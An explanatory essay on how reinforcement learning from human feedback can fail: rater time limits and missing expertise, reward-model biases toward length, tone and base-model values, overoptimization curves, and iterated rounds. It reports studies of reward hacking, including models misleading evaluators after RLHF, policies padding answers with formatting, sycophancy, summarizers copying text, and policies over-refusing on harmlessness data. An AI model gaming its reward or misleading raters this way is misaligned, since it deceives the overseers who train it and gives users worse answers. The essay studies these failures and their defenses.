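Paid raters sometimes work under short time limits. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which relays a 2023 Bloomberg investigation, reports that people reviewing answers from Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes for each. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reposts a Guardian article about raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that evaluates Google's AI. One rater describes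 a limit of ten minutes per task, and another says that tightening constraints made her question the quality of her work. These individual accounts don't show what is typical across the industry.

More time doesn't help a rater much if they don't understand the subject. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report, new guidelines told them not to skip prompts that need specialized knowledge. They had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if it was missing much of the information or involved harmful content that required special consent. One contractor objected that skipping had been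 a way to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. A rater who knows no medicine can judge whether an answer about a drug is clearly laid out. This becomes a problem when developers combine such judgments into one overall preference. If one answer is tidier and the other gives the right dose, a rater who understands only the layout will choose the tidier one. A reward model fitted to that choice is trained to score the answer with the wrong dose higher, unless the developers use the rater's note to discard or reinterpret the comparison.

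If Google's description is right, the ratings are used more to measure the product than to train it, which brings them closer to validation. But raters who can't recognize a wrong dose will miss it either way.

### Helping raters see more

Defenders of human feedback can reply that these are faults in how companies organize rating, and that raters can do much better with more time, expert knowledge, tools or AI assistance. The white lines in OpenAI's simulation were a simple tool that worked. Wen and colleagues themselves relied on groups of readers without time limits to establish which answers were correct. People can therefore often judge reliably, but such careful work is too expensive for large-scale training.

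Experts help when their expertise matches the question. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, which quotes a 2025 Wired report, says GlobalLogic's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a PhD and were typically writers, teachers and people from creative fields. They can probably judge an essay well, but a degree in literature doesn't help much with a question about drug doses. The same report says GlobalLogic seemed to be using their ratings to train a system that would rate answers automatically. Such a system could apply the experts' judgment to far more answers, but it would tend to learn any systematic errors they made.

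Adding more raters of the same kind does little to catch flaws that few people notice. Suppose 10% of raters notice a serious flaw in answer A, and they all choose B. Of the other 90%, who miss it, 80% choose A because it reads better. A then wins 72% of the comparisons, however many the developers collect, and the reward model learns to score A higher.

Making the flaw easier to notice can reverse the result, but with these numbers A keeps winning until 37.5% of raters notice it. A tool that doubled the share from 10% to 20% would look impressive in a test of how many flaws raters catch, yet A would still win 64% of the time. It would be better to let a single well-founded objection count, just as engineers validating a cockpit would not ignore a dangerous fault that only one of five pilots found. If each rater has a 10% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one of five notices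 it is 41%, while the chance that a majority does is below 1%.

AI critiques could make such objections more common. A critic model points to possible errors in an answer, and the rater checks them. This is often easier than finding errors unaided, especially in a long program. Other forms of assistance include breaking a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, and having two AI models debate the answer. Wen and colleagues write that most research on these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, except for Saunders and colleagues' (2022) work on AI critiques. Assistance could raise raters' average accuracy mostly by helping them catch easy errors, while training still rewards answers whose errors they miss.

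A tool that catches deliberately planted errors may miss the errors that RLHF produces. Wen and colleagues tested a method that looks for signs of bad output in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programming model that had become misleading through RLHF.

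Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgments from fully informed raters with many cheap ones from raters who see less. They also suggest letting raters question the policy about what happened outside their view, though raters would need a way to check that its answers are true. The fully informed judgments at least give developers something to compare ordinary ratings with, so they can examine the answers on which the two groups disagree.

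### What a cockpit test has that a comparison lacks

Raters' limited view does not by itself prevent validation. Engineers may test a cockpit mock-up in dim light to learn whether pilots can read the instruments. The engineers know what the altimeter shows, so if it shows 8,000 feet and the pilot reads 3,000, they have found a fault in the cockpit. In an ordinary rater comparison, nobody knows what the rater should have seen, so the rater's mistakes are recorded as preference data.

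Raters' limited view weakens preference feedback most on the intended environment, one of NASA's four tests of validation, because a rater who reads a log or a confident summary often can't tell whether the product worked. Chatbot users may see no more than raters when they read an answer, but they may discover after the conversation ends that the software doesn't run or the dose was wrong.

Raters who see only part of what happened may still apply the right expectations, but they apply them to what they believe happened. Recruiting the expected users as raters doesn't solve this, since they may not be able to see a hidden error either. Stopping to revise also depends on somebody noticing a discrepancy, and OpenAI could correct its robot hand because somebody did. These objections mostly don't apply where raters can see what matters, as with a poem, the tone of a reply or the grace of a backflip.

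## What happens to the raters' judgment when a model is trained against the reward model

Even when raters can see everything that matters, as with a poem, their judgment reaches the language model only through the reward model. Fitting the reward model already loses part of that judgment. The fixed-checker argument is about the later step of training the language model against the reward model.

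### How well reward models predict raters

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the rater's choice the higher score. *DualEval* (2026) reports this for two reward models, using chatbot answers where people had picked a clear winner:

| | Coding | Math | Miscellaneous | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary reward model | 73.9% | 87.5% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Public reward model | 57.3% | 70.8% | 65.5% | 59.6% |
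| Number of pairs | 195 | 120 | 200 | 376 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the public model is not much use on coding. Outside math, the proprietary model correctly predicts people's choices about as often as InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another, which was 73% of the time. A reward model may be able to exceed that rate, because it can average out many of the raters' one-off mistakes.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report that labelers agreed with one another on 66.9% of pairs of news summaries, and that a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters matched labelers' choices on the same task 66.5% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, 66.9% agreement means that each labeler matches a common standard about 79% of the time, so a reward model that had learned the standard perfectly would score 79%. But if labelers agree completely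 on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, even a perfect reward model would score only 66.9%. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether the reward model has learned nearly everything there was to learn or is about 13 points short.

Pairs with a known better answer are a clearer test. *IsoVRBench* (2026) provides such pairs for video, for example by generating one of the two videos with fewer processing steps. People picked the better video in 84 to 100% of pairs, depending on the type of flaw, and outscored the best of nine reward models on every type. Two of the gaps are within the margin of error because people rated only 45 pairs of each type, and reward models for text may do better. But at least some of the shortfall comes from the reward models and not from noisy labels.

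Reward models also do worse where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), one large reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.25 with human scores across 500 cases, but only 0.17 across the 375 cases with the most disagreement. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because there is less shared judgment to predict when people disagree. On controversial topics, it also matters whose judgment the scores resemble. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) finds that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

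### Length, tone and other correlates

A reward model can also learn to reward features that merely tend to accompany good answers. To test for this, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, so it gave too much credit for length. It had still learned a good deal about content, since it almost always gave a lower score to summaries that swapped the roles of the people involved.

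Sycophancy, which includes telling users what they want to hear, is another common example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside wordiness as a surface feature that training can amplify.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured what a small open reward model learned from Anthropic's 160,800 public comparisons by comparing versions of the model from before and after it was trained on them. GPT-4 Turbo marked every answer for 19 features. The data was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. Revel and colleagues then estimated how much each feature added to an answer's score with the others held constant.

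Before the reward model was trained on the comparisons, harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points. Afterwards it raised the score by 2.09 points, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The comparisons therefore moved the reward model toward what the developers wanted but did not fully remove its earlier preference for eloquence.

The trained model still gave the higher score to the answer that raters had rejected in 26% of pairs, even though these were the pairs it had trained on:

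| Did the reward model agree with the raters? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |

The agreement rates in the last column evidently leave out the 73% of pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo mostly agreed with the reward model rather than the raters on the pairs where the reward model never matched the raters' labels. These labels may have been mistakes. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time, so the data probably contains many mistaken labels, and ignoring them would be an improvement. Or GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share assumptions from their training on text, in which case both may be disagreeing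 with the raters for the same bad reason. Revel and colleagues could not check this second explanation because they had no access to the pretraining data.

They did find that tone could skew the reward model's scores. When another language model rewrote a sample of the answers in a different style, the reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by about 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. This effect is small, but it favors a positive tone that the raters had not asked for.

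### Values from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large body of text, and that base model influences the scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

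The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the questions. On positive questions, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual success and ability relatively high, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships relatively high. The probabilities that the pretrained models gave these words already differed in the same way.

Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

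One-word answers are an unusual test, and the study did not train any policies, so it doesn't show how much of the difference would reach a chatbot's users. But it does show that a reward model contains preferences that no rater supplied. A developer could change the working specification by switching base models, without collecting any new comparisons.

### The rise and fall of summary quality

These errors might not matter if training never exploited them. To test whether it does, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to summarize Reddit posts, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward went with lower human preference. The most heavily trained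 policies had moved extremely far from the starting model, and one reached a KL divergence of 250.

Labelers' comparisons had trained the reward model, and labelers' comparisons also exposed its failure, which the reward itself did not show.

With a suitable penalty, the method worked well. People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate examples. The researchers also optimized summaries for ROUGE, a standard formula based on word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward. The reward model was a fixed checker whether it succeeded or failed, but it was better than ROUGE because it contained information from people.

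### Two formulas for overoptimization

Human judgments are too expensive for mapping this curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in their place. This model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized answers against the smaller models using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself.

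The results fit two simple formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

gold score (best-of-n) = d × (α − β × d)

gold score (reinforcement learning) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here, α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly further optimization erodes it (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α / 2β. Gao and colleagues give the fitted values only as graphs, so take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration:

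| Answers sampled, n | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, choosing the best of 22,000 answers is no better than choosing the best of six. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In reinforcement learning, a larger reward model left α about the same and reduced β. The peak is where log d = α/β − 1, so even a modest reduction moves it a long way. With α = 1:

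| d | KL divergence | Gold score, smaller reward model (β = 0.5) | Gold score, larger reward model (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

The smaller reward model's peak is 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7. The larger one's is 1.79, at about 20.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the labels little better than chance. Above it, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the later decline. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many did. Policy size had little effect on where the gold score peaked, which was at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

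Random errors in the reward model cannot alone explain the decline. Suppose the reward is true quality plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and quality has three times the variance of the noise. Each extra point of reward then brings 0.75 points of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where its scores stop tracking quality. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well past the point where it helps. Similarly, the three-answer example included a rare answer whose reward was too high.

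### Whose error the peak reveals

One of the riddles in the study by Gao and colleagues was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As the policy sampled more answers, the reward model picked these:

| Answers sampled | Answer picked | Reward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

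In the tornado example, the reward model departs from its gold standard. But the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer. The gold model was itself a reward model fitted to the choices of InstructGPT's raters, and its labels were correct only by definition. The peak in the gold score therefore shows where optimizing against the smaller model stops raising the larger model's score, but not whether the larger model, or the raters behind it, were right.

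Gao and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing the mismatch they measured from a second one, between the labels and what people actually intended. Their experiments cannot detect this second mismatch, which they illustrate with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

The judges in the summarization study were people, but the same limit applies. The decline showed that the reward model no longer predicted labelers' preferences. It didn't show whether those preferences were good. Stiennon and colleagues had reason to care about the difference because, in an earlier project on learning summaries from human feedback, labelers liked the model's summaries but the researchers thought them fairly poor. The model copied heavily from the source text, which the labelers preferred. If a reward model had predicted those labelers' preferences perfectly, their approval would not have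 peaked and then declined, but the researchers would still have been unhappy with the summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labelers closely and monitoring their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. This brought the labels closer to what the designers intended but removed some of the independence that validation needs. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the warning sign was that evaluators' approval kept rising instead of peaking, while the models' correctness barely changed.

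### What newer studies have found

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. With a standard penalty, quality may stop improving without falling. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports one run in which the gold score peaked at step 370 and stayed level until training ended at step 600, while the reward kept rising. It calls the difference between reward and gold score "rent". The answers with the most rent tended to have structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers. Self-praise was rare, and no answer addressed the grader directly. This failure is milder than a collapse in quality, but users still get answers padded with features that add nothing.

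Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, published in November, asked whether developers can predict such behavior before training. Suppose a team wants to replace its reward model. Their method is:

1. Sample about 16 answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score every answer with the old and new reward models and take the difference.
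3. Count a feature of interest in each answer, such as headings.
4. Calculate the covariance between the feature and the score difference, prompt by prompt, and average the results.

For example, suppose four answers to a prompt have 0, 2, 4 and 6 headings, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The covariance is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.5, which is positive, so the method predicts more headings. If the new model raised every score by the same amount, the covariance would be zero and the method would predict no change in the number of headings.

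Wang and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy that already used about 16 headings or bold phrases and 15 list markers per answer. They edited the reward model to raise or lower the scores for particular features and recorded their forecasts before 54 training runs. They left two of the eight edits out of the main analysis because answer length had run out of control. For the other six, the method gave consistent forecasts for 20 changes and got the direction of all 20 right. It explained 82% of the variation in formatting and length. When they swapped in three better reward models, forecasts made in advance explained 66%.

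This strongly supports the fixed-checker argument, at least in a small model. The forecast uses only the policy's answers and the two sets of scores, and no information about what raters wanted or why they chose as they did.

Predicting quality was harder. Early in training, the method's ranking of the six edits by their effect on rent had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual order. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had reversed to −0.77. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, since the edits' actual effects at step 25 also ranked them in nearly the opposite order from step 200. The three better reward models kept their order, and all reduced rent early in training. Developers may therefore be able to predict that answers will get longer, but not how much that will reduce quality after a long run.

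Collecting more comparisons also has limits. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises from 2.5 at 600 comparisons to 3.6 at 300,000. If the pattern continued, an equal further increase would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The study used no human labels and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real project. The result suggests that buying more comparisons of the same kind soon becomes a very expensive way to delay the peak.

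### Early stopping, KL penalties and ensembles

The simplest defense is to stop training before quality falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. The penalty allowed a higher reward at a given distance from the starting model but not a measurably higher gold score, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

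A firm penalty seems to prevent most of the decline. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, quality fell by at most 0.007 standard deviations with penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.05, and 0.067 with a weight of 0.001. But a penalty doesn't stop the policy from learning the wrong features. When the November forecasting study raised the scores for headings and lists, a penalty four times as strong roughly halved the eventual increase in formatting but left the initial rate of increase about the same.

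Developers also have to decide how far training may move the model from its starting point. The analysis by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Each tenfold increase in comparisons would then justify raising the limit by only about 2.3. This rule is useful for scaling up, but the initial limit still depends on how well the comparisons carry over to new prompts, which developers have to estimate.

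Another defense is to score each answer with an ensemble of several reward models. Developers can average the scores or subtract a penalty when the scores disagree, since disagreement suggests that the answer is unlike those in the training data. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If they all overvalue length because the raters did, they will all give a long, useless answer too high a score.

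Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several defenses on a policy with half a billion parameters. PPO and GRPO are common reinforcement learning algorithms, here without an added defense or KL penalty:

| Method | Peak gain in gold score | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
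| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 36 |
| Training for the worst plausible reward | 0.79 | 33 |
| Training for the smallest worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |

The last method, the researchers' own, considers a range of rewards that could plausibly be the true one and limits how far the policy could fall short of the best policy for any of them. In practice, it adds a bonus for high-reward answers that the policy rarely gives, so the policy doesn't concentrate too heavily on a few answers.

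Both ensembles peaked below ordinary training, so in this test developers would have done better to stop a plain GRPO run at the right moment. Ensembles may still be useful, because the table records only the best point of each run, and a developer who can't tell when quality peaks may care more about how slowly it falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles did reduce overoptimization. The people who ran the comparison also developed the winning method, and the gold standard was again a reward model rather than people.

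The researchers used a stronger reward model to choose their method's settings, including how much to distrust the training reward. In a real project, such an outside measurement would usually come from people judging the policy's answers during training.

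## Whether new comparisons in each round restore validation

The fixed-checker argument describes a single round of RLHF, but in iterated RLHF developers collect new comparisons and refit the reward model each round. People therefore see what training has produced, including answers that exploit the reward model, and their objections change the scores. This suggests that the checker isn't fixed across rounds. Developers also have a practical reason to iterate, since according to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the projects behind Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 both showed that repeated rounds can significantly improve a model.

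### Raters in a refinement loop

Iterated RLHF looks much like counterexample-guided refinement, the loop in which a checker keeps returning cases where a candidate fails:

| | Program synthesis | Iterated RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A program | The latest policy and the reward model behind it |
| Query | Does this program fail on any input? | Which of these two answers is better? |
| Counterexample | An input on which the program fails | A pair in which raters prefer the answer with the lower reward |
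| Revision | A new program that handles this input | A refitted reward model and a policy trained against it |
| End | The checker finds no more failures | The developers decide to stop |

The reward model checks the policy during training. Between rounds, raters check the reward model as part of the candidate. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), a mathematical treatment, calls the source of these judgments a "preference oracle", which the training process queries in batches.

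In the three-answer example, the policy initially gave Answer 3, the poor one with irrelevant references, 2% of the time, and only about 20 in every 1,000 pairs compared it with Answer 1, the best one. After hard optimization, the policy gives Answer 3 86% of the time, and the number of such pairs rises to about 240. If raters in the second round recognize that the references are irrelevant, they mostly choose Answer 1. If refitting the reward model then removes its bonus for references entirely, restarting from the original model and optimizing just as hard produces Answer 1 more than 99% of the time and raises mean quality from 0.47 to 0.90. But if the raters overvalue the references as much as the reward model does, their choices in those 240 pairs confirm its error.

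The analogy with program synthesis is loose, partly because its checker searches for failures, while raters see only the answers the policy happens to produce. If a policy gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 1,000 pairs (2,000 answers) has only an 18% chance of containing one.

Raters also make mistakes. With the sound oracle that Jha and Seshia assume, a single counterexample is enough to reject a program, but a single contrary choice by a rater may be an error. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model fitted to people's labels did not match 25% of them in Anthropic's data and 20% in a set of Reddit summary comparisons. People label the hardest pairs over several rounds in this method, and wrong labels are hard to tell from difficult cases, so the errors can carry over from one round to the next.

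Iterated RLHF does not certify success either. As with a counterexample query, a round without new objections shows only that raters found none in the answers they saw.

If the raters' judgments are the specification, more rounds of comparisons bring training closer to those judgments without changing them, whether or not they are right. Even a perfect match would therefore not show that the feedback is validation.

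### What fresh comparisons fix

Christiano and colleagues normally collected new comparisons throughout training, but in one test they collected all of them at the beginning, when the agent could barely play. On Pong, a video game in which two players try to hit a ball past each other, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

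The "rater" in these runs was a program that compared clips by their actual game score, so it made no errors of judgment. The researchers used 5,500 of its labels. The problem was that the clips came from early play, and the reward model learned only part of how the game is scored. An agent early in training presumably loses many points and wins few, so its clips contain more information about losing than about winning. Later comparisons could have compared an endless rally with a winning shot.

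This is strong evidence that reward models should be trained on comparisons of the policy's current behavior. But the improvement was a closer match to the game's score, which was fixed before training began, so the new comparisons improved verification without turning it into validation.

Simple tasks may not need new comparisons in each round. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Collecting comparisons only at the start worked about as well as collecting them throughout training. But for summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained with continuing feedback almost two thirds of the time.

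At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, and trained new reward models and policies on the new and old comparisons together. Their reward models had been least reliable at high scores, which they blamed on a shortage of data there. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first comparisons come from the initial model, whose answers mostly earn low rewards.

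To check that the improvement didn't come just from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the original comparisons. The other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the original set, comparisons of answers picked with the help of a reward model, and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

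The later comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the original kind of data, but only 67% on data from the weekly rounds, where both replies tended to be good. Even with weekly refitting, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies didn't match what the reward models predicted.

Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves raters with less to compare. In the three-answer example, 74% of the pairs in the second round would compare Answer 3 with itself. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by having crowdworkers talk to several versions of the model from different points in training.

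Crowdworkers both supplied the comparisons in this project and judged the results. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group who trained it. A good result shows that training fitted the model to their judgments, but not that those judgments capture what the developers care about. The result may also reflect quirks of the rating process that the model learned to exploit.

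### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Repeated rounds with human raters are slow and expensive. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated rounds using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then refitted the reward model and trained a policy against it with a very weak KL penalty.

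In the first round, the policy's gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores at these distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method. Few developers would knowingly let a policy move so far from its starting point, so extra rounds would probably add less to a carefully stopped single round than they did in the study.

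Wolf and colleagues tried several ways of using the earlier comparisons and found that keeping them all worked best. Refitting only to the newest batch still prevented the collapse, so the benefit came partly from the new answers and not only from a larger dataset. A learner that forgets old comparisons can return to a mistake it has already corrected, which is also why program synthesizers usually keep old counterexamples.

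A better reward model did not always correct a policy that had already overoptimized. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming too uniform after prolonged training. When each round started from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's own starting point, results improved steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the original model was the safest choice, but it discarded any useful changes from the previous round.

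The study gives good evidence that repeated rounds bring reward models closer to their raters. It can't show more than that because, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model both supplied the comparisons and scored the outcome.

### The summarizer that copied

Ziegler and colleagues ran the early OpenAI project in which human labelers liked summaries that the researchers thought poor. For each Reddit post or news article, a labeler chose the best of four summaries. The researchers kept collecting choices on the current policy's summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, so this was iterated RLHF with very short rounds.

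With 60,000 labels, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers approved:

| The trained policy compared with | Preferred on Reddit posts | Preferred on news |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| A model trained only to imitate examples | 97% | 80% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

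The last row poses the biggest problem for the method. Labelers preferred the output of a trivial rule that copies the opening of the text to the output of the model trained on 60,000 labels. They also preferred the rule's output to summaries written by people 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news.

Perhaps the labelers were right, and the researchers were wrong to want original wording. The labelers' instructions were to favor accurate, useful summaries and mark down information that wasn't in the text. There was no instruction about copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, 26 of the copying policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained on examples.

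But Ziegler and colleagues did not think accuracy explained the labelers' strong preference for copies over human-written summaries. They suspected that some labelers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check a summary. They concluded that the labelers had evaluated something different from the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. When the researchers chose among four Reddit summaries themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with labelers less than half the time.

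Retraining the reward model couldn't fix the copying, because labelers continued to approve of it and every new batch of choices reinforced it. Constant updating also made quality control harder. By the time the checks identified a careless labeler, that person's choices might already have influenced the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect future comparisons in separate batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trained. The policy would then have a more fixed checker within each round, but people would have time to inspect the data between rounds.

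### A run that no labeler could stop

Another failure in the same project came from a programming error. The researchers were training a model to write positive, happy continuations of a text when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever the reward model scored lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also affected the KL penalty, which kept the text natural. Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

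The labelers' judgment was sound, but with the sign reversed, a more accurate reward model of their preferences would only have led the policy more reliably to the text they liked least. Their choices couldn't have revealed the error either, because a labeler who sees four explicit continuations can pick the least bad one, and that choice looks like any other in the data.

The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker halt the production line, so that any single labeler could stop a run that had gone wrong. NASA's account of validation includes the same power to stop.

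### When disagreement changes the instructions

The other half of NASA's fourth test is whether a failure can change what the developers asked for. Rater disagreement can lead to such a change only if developers investigate it rather than just add it to the data.

Bai and colleagues found fault with one of their own instructions. To collect data on harmlessness, they asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two replies. The resulting data covered bad behavior thoroughly but included few examples of good replies to harmful requests. The policy could score well by refusing, but the researchers wanted it to act as what they called a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it.

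More comparisons under the same instruction would not have helped much. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead of the worst. In early trials, some crowdworkers found it confusing to look for the least harmful reply while trying to provoke a harmful one, so the researchers decided the new task needed clearer instructions. The other two changes, however, came from the researchers' own study of the scores and the data.

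OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company usually updates the Model Spec in response to public feedback, problems staff notice during development and testing, policy changes, and new capabilities or products. If training accidentally teaches a model something that conflicts with the document, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the text. Rater comparisons could therefore lead to a revision if someone notices the conflict and decides the document is at fault. User complaints can also make a company reconsider, as they did before OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025, but only after the model is in use.

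In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models are becoming smarter and taking more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The stated reason for this major change to the written requirements was what models can now do, not a pattern of disagreement among raters.

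The public ranking exercise described earlier, reported in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), is the best recent example of people's preferences changing a requirement. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their rankings. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

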